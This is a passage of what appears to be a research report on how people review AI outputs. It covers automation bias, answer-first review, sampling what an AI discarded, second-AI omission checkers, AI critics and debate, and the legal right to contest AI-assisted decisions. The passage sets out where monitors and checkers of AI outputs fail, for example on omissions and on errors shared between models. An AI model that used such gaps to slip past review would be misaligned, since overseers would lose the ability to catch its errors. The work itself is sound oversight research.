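Reviewers also miss errors because they are saving effort. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in a review summarised by *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), attributed both complacency and automation bias to how people divide their attention. A busy person pays less attention to whatever the machine appears to be handling. If so, people should defer to the machine more when checking is harder, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports research that found this. The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest the same.

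Sánchez offers a similar explanation for why AI helps so much in breast screening. The system marks a spot on the image and the radiologist only has to look at it, whereas checking a written diagnosis takes about as much reasoning as making one. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Sánchez presents the explanation as a hypothesis, because no trial has compared the two kinds of task directly.

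Some people don't intend to check. In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) built a tool for literature reviews that pauses at set points until a researcher approves the result. After using it briefly, 22 of 63 participants said they would trust its summaries and reports without further checking. The number who would do so in a real review may be higher or lower.

Correct outputs build trust, which makes the next error harder to catch. Dratsch and colleagues relied on this when they made the first 10 suggestions correct. But they had no group that saw errors from the start, so their results don't show how much of the deference came from those 10 cases. Visible faults can destroy trust quickly. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians rejected one system's reasoning 50 times because it was circular or included something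 made up, and in 49 of those cases they also ranked its final output second or third. The error in Mrs Lind's summary isn't visible, so it wouldn't reduce the officer's trust.

The rarity of errors may matter even for someone who never tires. Imagine that every output gives the reviewer some level of suspicion, x. For correct outputs x varies around 0, and for wrong ones it varies around d′, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. A reviewer who wants as few wrong decisions as possible should reject an output when

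x > d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d′.

The rarer the errors, the more suspicious an output must look before a reviewer should reject it. With a d′ of 1.5, he should catch 77% of the errors if half of the outputs are wrong, 24% if one in ten is wrong, and only 1% if one in a hundred is. His catch rate falls because most of what looks suspicious to him is correct when errors are that rare, not because he has become careless.

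This calculation treats a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad. If wrongly refusing Mrs Lind is nine times as bad as rejecting a correct conclusion, then when one in ten of the AI's conclusions is wrong, the officer should lower his threshold for rejecting them to where it was when half were wrong, and he should again catch 77% of the errors. An officer whose managers complain about every override but never hear about wrongful refusals has an incentive to raise the threshold, which means missing more errors.

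Tests with planted errors may overstate how well reviewers catch errors at work, because seeing so many errors may keep them more alert. The outputs were wrong in 22% of Biro's messages and 30% of Dratsch's last 40 mammograms. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), half of the mammograms given to radiologists showed cancer, compared with about one in 200 women in ordinary screening. Direct evidence on how well reviewers catch rare errors in AI-written text is hard to find.

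The evidence that time pressure makes reviewers miss AI errors is weak. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, a time limit did not make automation bias more frequent among pathologists, but it did seem to make the bias more severe, moving their answers closer to the AI's wrong answer. The experiment had few cases of automation bias, so it could easily have missed a change in frequency.

Expertise gives reviewers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's test were still wrong more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found stronger protection. Inexperienced readers called 63.3% of readings unremarkable without the AI, but only 23.3% when the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Very experienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable in both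 cases. However, each group made only 30 of these readings with the AI and 30 without it.

Relying on AI may also make experts less skilled. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. Before their centres introduced AI, they found adenomas (growths that can become cancer) in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after its introduction, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without AI. The study had no comparison group, so a change in the patients could also explain the drop.

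Reviewers' failure to catch bad advice may not be specific to AI. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, physicians received the same wrong advice from either an AI or what they believed was a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount. An officer might therefore be just as likely to follow a senior colleague's bad summary, but a single AI system can give the same bad advice on thousands of files.

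### People and AI together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. People with AI generally did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The losses were in tasks that involved making decisions, while tasks that involved creating something tended to show gains. Adding the AI tended to help when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to worsen the result when the AI was better.

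The experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, so few can have used large language models. Later medical trials mostly fit the pattern. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through difficult cases with or without GPT-4, which made no measurable difference to their scores. GPT-4 alone scored far higher than either group. *AI Consilium* cites a second trial by Goh and colleagues, on managing patients' care. Physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and they did not automatically beat GPT-4 alone. *AI Consilium* also cites a meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues, which found that clinicians with a language model outperform unaided clinicians on several measures of diagnosis. However, results differed widely between studies, and there was a substantial risk of publication bias.

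| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating mammograms (*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*) | 61% | 73% | 65% |
| Diagnosing difficult cases (Goh and colleagues, in Sánchez) | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Answering dermatology questions (Chanda and colleagues) | 70.8% | 87.5% | 82.6% |

The first and third rows give the share of correct answers, and the second gives median scores on a marking scheme. Chanda and colleagues don't compare their physicians with CORA working alone, but their counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%).

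The same counts show why the physicians ended up less accurate than CORA. CORA was wrong in 92 decisions, and the physicians still finished with the right answer in 31 of them. But they finished with a wrong answer in 67 decisions where CORA was right. This fits the inequality for p, H and F. The physicians were fairly good at resisting wrong answers, but CORA gave so many more right ones that rejecting even a modest share of those outweighed the benefit. The problem gets worse with a more accurate system, and CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, which is well behind current models.

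These results don't show that an office would do better without the officer. The averages count all errors equally, but an office may care much more about a wrongful refusal than a wrongful award. CORA's 87.5% could also be measured only because somebody had already settled the right answers. An office that buys a system to summarise claims usually has no such figure for its own files.

The trials show that reviewers also make mistakes by rejecting correct outputs, and that this can be more common than accepting wrong ones. In 61 of the decisions in Chanda's study, a physician who had started with a wrong answer kept it (or moved to another wrong one) after seeing CORA's right one. Physicians abandoned a right answer because CORA was wrong only 17 times. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* also reports both kinds of mistake in the same group of physicians. With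 an ordinary reasoning model, they trusted a wrong output 67 times and distrusted a correct one 37 times. They made fewer such mistakes overall with an agentic system, which uses external tools and shows its steps. A general warning not to trust the AI might have prevented some of the 67 mistakes, but it would probably have added to the 37.

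## Ways to keep the reviewer's judgement independent

Changing how an AI presents its advice may not give reviewers the help they need to tell right outputs from wrong ones. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people received advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. The presentation changed how often people followed the advice, but not how well they distinguished correct advice from flawed advice. When people overrode the AI, they were more than twice as likely to introduce a mistake as to correct one.

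To check the AI's conclusion more reliably, the reviewer probably needs something to compare it with, such as an answer he wrote down before seeing it, a sample of the items the AI set aside, a check by a second AI, or an argument for the opposite result.

### Answering before seeing the AI's conclusion

For Mrs Lind's claim, the procedure would be:

1. The officer reads the 64-page file while the system hides the summary and the recommendation.
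2. He records "award" or "refuse", the pages he relied on and how sure he is.
3. The system locks his answer and shows him the AI's.
4. If the answers differ, he compares the pages behind each of them.
5. If he can't settle the difference, a colleague who has the file adjudicates.

The reviewer would record "award, page 31", and the AI's output would read "refuse, page 31". Since both cite the same page, he could find the cause of the disagreement in a minute or two.

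Zhang and colleagues' document-assessment tool, DOCUEVAL, enforces most of this. Reviewers must finish their own evaluation before they can see the AI's. The tool then shows the two side by side, highlights the differences, and gives a justification, source excerpts and the relevant policy clauses for each criterion. Reviewers can flag reasoning they think is wrong. Zhang and colleagues don't test whether reviewers catch more errors this way.

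The officer's answer depends heavily on what he reads first. If the system hides the word "Refuse" but shows him the summary, he will probably still write "refuse", because he can't learn about the gate from the summary. Even a tool that only points to key passages may influence him. Macnamara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis*, suggests that researchers may prioritise whatever an AI highlights over the rest of an article. She offers this as something to test and has no data on it.

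### Experiments on who answers first

In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Some saw the AI's findings straight away, and others had to record a provisional answer first. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. So answering first made them more independent, but it doesn't seem to have helped them tell when the AI was wrong.

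The extra step did not slow the radiologists down. It would probably slow the officer down, because a radiologist looks at the X-ray either way, while an officer who starts from a summary can decide without opening the file.

Confidence in a first answer seems to have a similar effect. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 answers from 27 people whose first answer differed from the AI's. The more confident they had been in their first answer, the less likely they were to adopt the AI's (odds ratio 0.58), after allowing for whether each answer was correct. An officer who is confident but wrong would therefore be harder to correct.

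Answering first also doesn't guarantee that the reviewer will keep that answer. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, the physicians all answered alone first but still gave up 17 of 48 right answers when the assistant was wrong.

### Cognitive forcing

Answering first is one kind of cognitive forcing, which adds a step to interrupt quick acceptance and make a person think. Doctors and pilots use checklists for this purpose. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three kinds with 199 people, who had to swap an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. People in these groups accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who got the suggestion with an ordinary explanation.

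They also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes the same trade-off and warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and worsen performance. An office that chooses a screen by asking its officers which one they prefer may well choose the least protective one.

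Later results are mixed. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing interventions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations in an experiment where 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The failure was greatest among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, which fits Buçinca and colleagues' finding that people who do enjoy it benefited more. But *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study by Li and colleagues in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced overreliance and improved people's predictions of diabetes.

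A more promising approach may be to have the reviewer answer smaller parts of the question. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 low-confidence questions, of which the AI got 46 right. Showing people the AI's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right. Where it was wrong, their accuracy rose by only 5.3 points, an increase that could be due to chance. This gap did not appear when people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the AI's answers.

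In Mrs Lind's case, the office could ask the officer "How far does she get on most days, and which page is that on?" before it shows him anything else. He couldn't find the answer in a recommendation to refuse, and the question would remind him of the words "on most days".

### Two independent answers

An office can also use first answers to measure how much its officers defer to the AI. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) considers only cases where a person's first decision differed from the AI's, and counts how often people switched when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

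The paper's main argument is that accuracy improves when people and an AI judge independently and their judgements are then combined. Suppose an officer working alone is right on 800 of 1,000 claims and the AI on 900, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be right on 720 claims, both wrong on 20, and disagree on 260. If a colleague settles 85% of the disagreements correctly, the office gets 720 + 221 = 941 claims right, 41 more than the AI alone.

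The benefit shrinks if the same files mislead both the officer and the AI. Suppose the officer is also wrong on 50 of the 100 claims the AI gets wrong. Then they disagree on only 200 claims, and the total falls to 750 + 170 = 920. Nobody rechecks the 50 claims where they agree on the wrong answer.

Macnamara raises related concerns about a proposal by Jansen and colleagues (2025) for research reviews, in which a second person extracts a data point only when the first disagrees with most of the AI models. If the first person also adjusted the prompts until the output looked right, the models' agreement may only reflect that person's reading. The second person also knows the material less well, because they see only the occasional disputed item. To guard against both problems, an office could also give its adjudicators some ordinary files, including some where the officer and the AI agreed.

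### The time it costs

A reviewer who reads the file first loses most of the time the AI was supposed to save. At a minute a page, 1,000 files like Mrs Lind's take 1,067 hours to read. Using the AI as a second reader may improve decisions, but it won't shorten the queue.

An office can save time by using the procedure on a sample. Reading 100 of the 1,000 files this way would take 107 hours. If the AI was wrong in 10 of them, its true error rate would probably lie between about 6% and 17%. That would give the office a good reason to open more files or stop using the system, though the sample alone doesn't protect the other 900 claimants.

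The office could also choose the claims where a mistake does the most harm. If 300 of the 1,000 recommendations were refusals, officers could read all 300 files first in 320 hours. Mrs Lind would be certain to get an independent reading, but nobody would find the mistaken awards.

A hurried officer might type "refuse" just to unlock the next screen. Requiring him to give page numbers would make that a little harder, and the office could check how long he had each file open before he answered.

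### Sampling what the AI set aside

Answering first doesn't help with files that nobody opens. Lawyers have the same problem in large lawsuits, where software sorts the documents that one side may have to hand over and people read only those it marks as probably relevant. To estimate how many relevant documents the software missed, lawyers use an elusion test, in which they read a random sample of the documents it discarded.

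Suppose a system has discarded 10,000 items. A reviewer reads 300 of them, drawn at random, and finds nothing relevant. If a share p of the discarded items is relevant, the chance of this happening is about

(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

The chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/300, or 1%. So he can be 95% confident that the system discarded no more than about 100 relevant items. If it kept 400 relevant items, its recall (the share of all relevant items that it found) could be as low as

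400 / (400 + 100) = 80%.

Even if the reviewer finds nothing relevant in a sample of the discarded items, the system could therefore still have lost a fifth of the relevant evidence. To show that the system kept at least 95% of that evidence, the reviewer would have to read roughly 1,400 discarded items and find nothing relevant.

The result also depends on how rare relevant items are. If the system had kept only 40 relevant items, the same clean sample of 300 would be consistent with a recall of 40/140, or 29%.

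These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every relevant item he reads. If he recognises only 70% of them, the upper limit on missed items rises from 100 to about 143, and recall could be as low as 74%. This is a realistic concern, because two researchers who worked with Mäntylä and colleagues both passed over the same relevant paper while screening abstracts. Mixing the discarded items with some that the system had kept, without telling the reviewer which were which, would help keep him from expecting to find nothing.

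Clark, Barton and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis*, reviewed earlier studies and found that wrong exclusion decisions by AI systems ranged from 1% to 83%, with a median of 28%. The models in those studies are old, but a range that wide suggests that an office should measure how often its own system makes this error on its own files.

Reading 300 abstracts at a minute each takes five hours, while reading 300 files as long as Mrs Lind's takes 320. In the office that ranked 400 claims and read only the top 100, an officer could read a random sample of 60 of the 300 unread claims, which would take 64 hours. If none of the 60 deserved a place in the top 100, up to about 13 of the 300 still might. Mrs Lind's claim, ranked 230th, would have a one-in-five chance of being in the sample.

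Mäntylä and colleagues recommend looking at borderline items instead of easy ones. One way to find them is to run several models and read every item on which they disagree, since at least one model must be wrong about each. Another is to ask for probabilities and start with the items nearest 0.5. Both methods find more mistakes per hour than a random sample, but an office would still need a random sample to estimate how many mistakes remain, because the items the models agree on may contain errors too.

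Sampling is also a poor way to find a single passage in a file. If the officer opened 10 of Mrs Lind's 64 pages at random, he would have a 16% chance of reading page 31.

### A second AI as checker

A second AI can compare every summary with its file, which no office could afford to have people do. The companion study to the scribe census (Fox and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether such checkers find omissions. The team made 500 pairs of medical notes, each consisting of a sound note and a copy with a single error. The error was a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered statement in the other 202.

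Removing a fact completely from the note was surprisingly difficult. About a third of the facts appeared in more than one place, and only 71 of 126 removal attempts passed verification.

On these pairs, eight checkers that each gave one overall verdict or score spotted most added or altered statements but did little better than guessing on omissions. The researchers tried asking the checkers about completeness, asking them eight times, and having a program rewrite the instructions. These changes affected how many notes the checkers flagged but did not make them usefully better at picking out the flawed ones.

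Fox and colleagues think this is because the question "Is anything missing?" gives the model no text to check, whereas a false statement is on the page.

What worked better was to turn the missing fact into something the model could look up:

1. A model reads only the transcript and lists the important facts, about 39 per consultation.
2. A second pass removes duplicates and unsupported items and grades how much each fact matters.
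3. For each fact, a model answers a closed question: is this in the note?
4. The system flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

For Mrs Lind, the list would include "On most days she does not get past her garden gate." The model would look for that in the summary, fail to find it, and flag the page. The model making the list should never see the summary, because the summary would influence which facts it lists.

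This procedure flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the sound ones. A single long prompt instructing a model to list and check the facts together flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, respectively. Both methods had a d′ of about 1.2, compared with 0.23 for the ordinary checker that flagged nearly a third of the sound notes.

The list alone explains only about a third of the improvement, and the separate yes-or-no answers explain the rest. The way the system combines those answers also matters. When the researchers averaged them into one score, a single missing fact among 38 hardly changed the score. On a smaller set of notes, at the same false-alarm rate, averaging caught 7.6% of the omissions and the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%.

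The step-by-step version cost $0.45 a note, compared with $0.046 for the single prompt, but it gives the reviewer the missing fact and the passage it came from, which he can check in seconds. The single prompt gives him only a low score, so he has to go through the whole note again.

### What the checker still misses

Even at the better of these detection rates, nearly two thirds of the flawed notes went unflagged. The physicians in Biro's patient-message test did about as well.

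Both methods almost always fail when the main statement of a fact is missing from the summary but a second mention remains elsewhere. The step-by-step version caught none of 57 such cases and the single prompt caught 4. Suppose Mrs Lind's summary left the gate out of the section on walking but included, under "home circumstances", that she rarely leaves her garden. The checker would find the fact and pass the summary, and an officer who read only the section on walking would still refuse her.

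The rates also changed on real notes from the three commercial scribes. The step-by-step version flagged 51.7% of the notes with a verified omission and 22.4% of those where the census found none. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. Some of these false alarms may be genuine omissions that the census missed. After the researchers reset its threshold, the single prompt caught 32.2% at a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. An office would have to set its own threshold in the same way, using summaries that people had already checked.

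The step-by-step version was worse than ordinary checkers at spotting false statements, because adding a false statement doesn't remove any fact from the list. An office using this version would need a second checker to catch false statements. The single prompt did well at spotting both false statements and omissions.

A physician's review gives these results some support. The physician looked at ten notes on which the step-by-step version and the best ordinary checker disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which, and agreed with the step-by-step version every time. But the physician co-wrote the paper and works for a company that runs AI checkers commercially. The medical transcripts are also much shorter than many case files, so a list of facts from Mrs Lind's 64 pages might be longer and less reliable.

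A checker may also share the weaknesses of the system it checks. If the model that wrote the summary treated the remark about the gate as unimportant, a copy of the same model might leave it off the list.

### AI critics

A checker decides whether to flag an output, while a critic describes possible flaws and leaves the decision to a person. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) found that people identified about 50% more flaws in summaries when given AI-written criticisms of them.

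Critics also invent problems. When McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues tested critics on computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), the critics sometimes described bugs that didn't exist, which could mislead a reviewer into a mistake he would otherwise have avoided. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. A critic would be most useful to the officer if it gave a page number for every criticism, so that he could dismiss the invented ones quickly.

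An AI's reasons can also help people notice what they have overlooked. In Mäntylä's study, both researchers had passed over a relevant paper about time pressure and improvisation in a software team. Both models had included it, and the researchers changed their decision after reading the models' reasons. Something similar happened in two of the other reviews.

Only a handful of these cases occurred among more than a thousand papers, and the researchers classed them as human errors because they had changed their minds after reading the AI's reasons. Some of those changes could have been deference to the AI, but the researchers had already made their own decisions, so its reasons could add to their judgement without replacing it.

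The AI's reasons can also help a reviewer spot a wrong label. In one review, a model often gave a correct rationale and then the wrong decision, probably because it mishandled the "not" in an exclusion rule. A reviewer could easily catch this error by reading the rationale, but not from the label "exclude" alone.

### Two AIs arguing opposite sides

In a debate, a different AI argues for each answer, and a human judge who hasn't read the source decides which answer is right. Researchers have mostly tested this with questions about long passages that only the debaters can read.

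The early results were discouraging. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, had people write one argument for a right answer and one for a wrong answer. Judges who read these arguments were no more accurate than judges who didn't, although short extracts from the passage did help.

In later experiments, the debaters could reply to each other and quote the passage. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the debaters were people. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing from a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used AI debaters, and a program checked that each quotation appeared in the passage.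 Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the passage nor the arguments.

A debate could help Mrs Lind even if the officer never opened her file. The AI arguing for an award would have a reason to search all 64 pages for evidence in her favour, the best of which is the gate. This is consistent with the limit on what the officer can learn from a summary, because the debater would bring him a new passage from the file. If both debaters had only the summary, neither could mention the gate.

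In these experiments, every question had one correct answer, and somebody always argued for it. The officer's case is harder because what counts as "most days" is partly a judgement. When a refusal is correct, the AI arguing for an award will still pick out the passages that make the refusal look wrong. Debates also take time to read, although an office could use them only for refusals or borderline claims.

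Debates and critics both depend on at least one AI detecting the problem, and models often make the same mistakes. In one of Mäntylä's reviews, the researchers wanted papers on using AI to test software. Both models also included several papers on testing AI itself, although the instructions explicitly distinguished the two. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Mäntylä and colleagues suggest that misconceptions common online may enter several models through their training data.

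If both debaters misread page 31 in the same way, the officer would hear two confident arguments based on that error. Using models from different developers might reduce this risk but wouldn't remove it.

### Which remedy finds which error

| Remedy | False statements in the output | Facts the output leaves out | Files hidden by a low ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer answers first, from the source record | Finds those that change his answer | Finds those that change his answer | Only if someone gives him the file |
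| Random sample of discarded items | Finds wrong labels in the sample | Poor at finding one passage in one file | Estimates how many the AI missed and finds a few |
| Second AI gives one overall verdict | Good | Little better than guessing | No |
| Second AI lists the facts, then checks each | Good in the single prompt, weak in the step-by-step version | Finds a quarter to a third | No |
| AI critic or debate | Good when it quotes the source | Possible if the AI reads the whole source record | Only if the office runs it on low-ranked files |

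An office could combine several of these methods. Suppose it has 1,000 summaries and one in ten leaves out a critical fact. Officers read 100 files at random before seeing the AI's output, which takes 107 hours, and find about 10 omissions. A second AI lists and checks the facts for the other 900. If it flags 24.6% of flawed summaries and 2.7% of sound ones, as in the benchmark, it catches about 22 of the 90 flawed summaries and wrongly flags about 22 sound ones. Officers then read those 44 files, which takes another 47 hours. About 68 flawed summaries still get through, but the office can estimate that number from the random sample and decide whether it is acceptable.

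## The right to contest a decision and the power to overturn it

In that example, about 68 flawed summaries get past every check the office runs. The people in those summaries will get the right result only if they challenge the decision and someone with the power to change it agrees.

### What a challenge needs

Mrs Lind first needs to be told that an AI worked on her claim. She could appeal without knowing this, but she would have no reason to ask for the one-page summary. The appeal panel might then overturn the refusal of her claim without learning that the AI had left out the garden gate.

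She also needs to see both the evidence and the AI's output. The summary shows her what the officer read, and the file lets her support a claim that the summary is wrong by pointing to page 31.

The appeal rules have to allow her grounds. If the office hears appeals only on whether the officer applied the 50-metre rule correctly, it could answer that he did, because the recorded distance was 200 metres.

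Then she needs a reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision and enough time to read her file. The file takes about an hour to read, but an appeals officer who has to close 20 cases in an eight-hour day has 24 minutes for each.

Finally, she needs a remedy. If the office agrees that the summary was incomplete, that is of little use to her unless it also makes a new decision and pays what it owes.

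*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) presents a design framework based on research published between 2016 and 2021. The framework has five system features: safeguards against harmful behaviour, controls for correcting or overriding a result, explanations, a way to request human review, and tools that let outsiders scrutinise the system. It also has six practices for how an organisation develops and monitors the system, one of which is to involve the people affected before building it.

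Two of the framework's points apply directly to the officer. A person at the end of the process may be no safeguard if he lacks the authority or ability to use more information than the AI gave him, and anyone who answers a challenge must be able to change the earlier decision. Alfrink and colleagues also want the affected person and the decision-maker to exchange arguments, because a reviewer who only looks at the case again may never learn why the person thinks the result is wrong.

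Appeals also put the work on the person who has been wronged, and they usually deal with one case at a time. Alfrink and colleagues therefore suggest letting third parties represent people and publicising appeals so that others can recognise the same problem in their own cases. Their framework combines other people's proposals, and they leave testing it to later work.

### Contesting compared with recourse

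A bank offering recourse (advice on getting a better result next time) might tell a rejected loan applicant to pay off an existing loan. If the advice is good, paying it off makes her more likely to repay a new loan and also changes the bank's decision. An applicant who contests the decision claims that she would have repaid the new loan anyway, so only the decision has to change.

For Mrs Lind, recourse is absurd. According to the counterfactual explanation from the office's small model, she would have received the allowance if her recorded distance had been 80 metres. To use this as recourse, she would have to become less able to walk, or tell the next interviewer less. She can instead use the explanation to contest the refusal, by checking where the recorded 200 metres came from.

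An office that offers only recourse also learns nothing about its own mistakes, since it treats every refusal as correct.

### Which decisions are contestable

Freiesleben and colleagues put this difference into formal terms. Let y be 1 if the person qualifies and 0 if not. Let x be the true facts about her that the system is meant to use, and x̃ the facts it has on record. The true probability that someone with facts x qualifies is p(x), the model's estimate is p̂, and τ is the probability above which the office makes an award. There are then three decisions to compare:

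- the decision that matches the truth, d* = y;
- the decision that the facts warrant, d(x), which is 1 if p(x) > τ and 0 otherwise;
- the decision the office actually made, d̂(x̃), which is 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ and 0 otherwise.

A decision, d̂(x̃), is normatively contestable if it differs from the correct decision, d*, and epistemically contestable if it differs from the decision that the full file supports, d(x). The refusal of Mrs Lind's claim is both, because she qualifies and her file shows it. If another claimant never told anyone about her bad days, refusing her may be reasonable given everything in her file and still be wrong. That decision would be normatively contestable, but she would have to supply new evidence to prove it wrong.

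The definitions also show that some explanations establish little. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that when a counterfactual explanation conflicts with a sound intuition that similar people should get the same result, it shows only that the model errs somewhere near the person's case, possibly about someone similar rather than about her.

Disagreement among equally good models is stronger evidence. Suppose the office could have chosen any of ten such models, and seven would refuse Mrs Lind while three would make an award. Either three or seven of the models are wrong, so one picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. That is a good reason to reopen the claim, although it doesn't show which answer is right. The result also assumes that the models all have accurate facts. If all ten were given a record that wrongly said "no walking aid", they could agree on the wrong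 answer.

Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, define contestability much more broadly, as a property that lets people challenge or influence either a particular outcome or the system's future decisions. They combine three quantities:

Contest(A) = α × XLC + β × SLC + γ × min SR.

XLC measures whether the explanations give each person something to act on, SLC measures whether challenges can succeed, and min SR is the success rate of the group that succeeds least often. The other letters are weights.

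Using the success rate of the least successful group is sensible, because a good average could hide that people without lawyers nearly always lose. But the rate also rises when the office accepts bad challenges, so an office that reversed every decision on request would get the maximum score on this term. The formal condition for SLC is also weak, because it requires only that each person could succeed on some input, and a challenge counts as successful if it triggers an audit. A system could therefore meet the condition and still leave Mrs Lind's refusal in place.

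Moreira and colleagues also turn their framework into a self-assessment score based on eight properties. These include traceability, independent audits and ease of contesting, but not the reviewer's power to change the result.

Under Freiesleben's definition, Mrs Lind's refusal is contestable because it is wrong, even if the office has no appeals form. Alfrink's framework would give her the form and a reviewer, but has no standard for deciding who should win. Moreira's score might help an office compare two systems, although a high score wouldn't show that wrong decisions get reversed.

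In *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025), 14 experts on AI regulation discussed a model that the French family benefits agency uses to predict welfare fraud. The model covers 13 million households and flags about 100,000 a year for investigation. A family can contest its own flag, but it would need other families to join in to show that the model flags certain groups too often. For this reason, the experts distinguished individual from collective challenges. They also distinguished courts from other channels, such as complaints to the agency, and warned that explanations and appeals are ineffective when the policy behind a system is flawed.

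### When the AI's output is legally the decision

The EU's main rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to health data such as Mrs Lind's.

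The Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling in SCHUFA (case C-634/21) made it less certain that an office avoids all this by having an officer press the button. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay debts. A lender had refused a woman a loan, and she asked SCHUFA about her data. The company told her the score and roughly how such scores work, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

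The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) held that producing a credit score can be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges were also concerned that, if only the bank made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the bank would lack the information to do so. The CJEU added that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, so it applies even if the affected person never invokes it.

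Suppose Mrs Lind's officers accept nearly every refusal the AI recommends. By analogy with SCHUFA, the recommendation could count as the decision, and Article 22 could apply even though an officer clicks to approve it. The analogy is limited because SCHUFA involved a numerical score and a separate company. Part of the reasoning depended on the information being split between two organisations, whereas Mrs Lind's office runs the system itself. A summary without a recommendation would be harder still to call a decision, even if it left the officer no way to reach the right answer.

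Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the ruling rests on a factual finding about how strongly banks relied on the score. A court would struggle to make such a finding about an office like Mrs Lind's, because a high acceptance rate could mean either that the officers deferred to the AI or that they agreed with it. The court would need other evidence, such as logs of which documents the officers opened or the answers they gave before seeing the AI's.

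### What the organisation must explain

When Article 22 applies, the GDPR also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The same court considered what this means in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her creditworthiness too low.

According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that automatically assesses a person's credit must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because the person couldn't be expected to understand it. It could be appropriate to tell them how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade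 secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law can't impose a general ban on access to such information.

Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* reports that if the result a company discloses differs from the one it actually used, the company has to explain how it reached the one it used. An office that deleted Mrs Lind's summary and generated a new one for her appeal would have trouble doing that.

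The words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation, which is hard to get from a language model because its own account of why it recommended refusal may not be faithful. The office could at least tell Mrs Lind what instructions the system had, which documents it read and what it wrote. It could also test whether adding the gate to the summary changes the recommendation.

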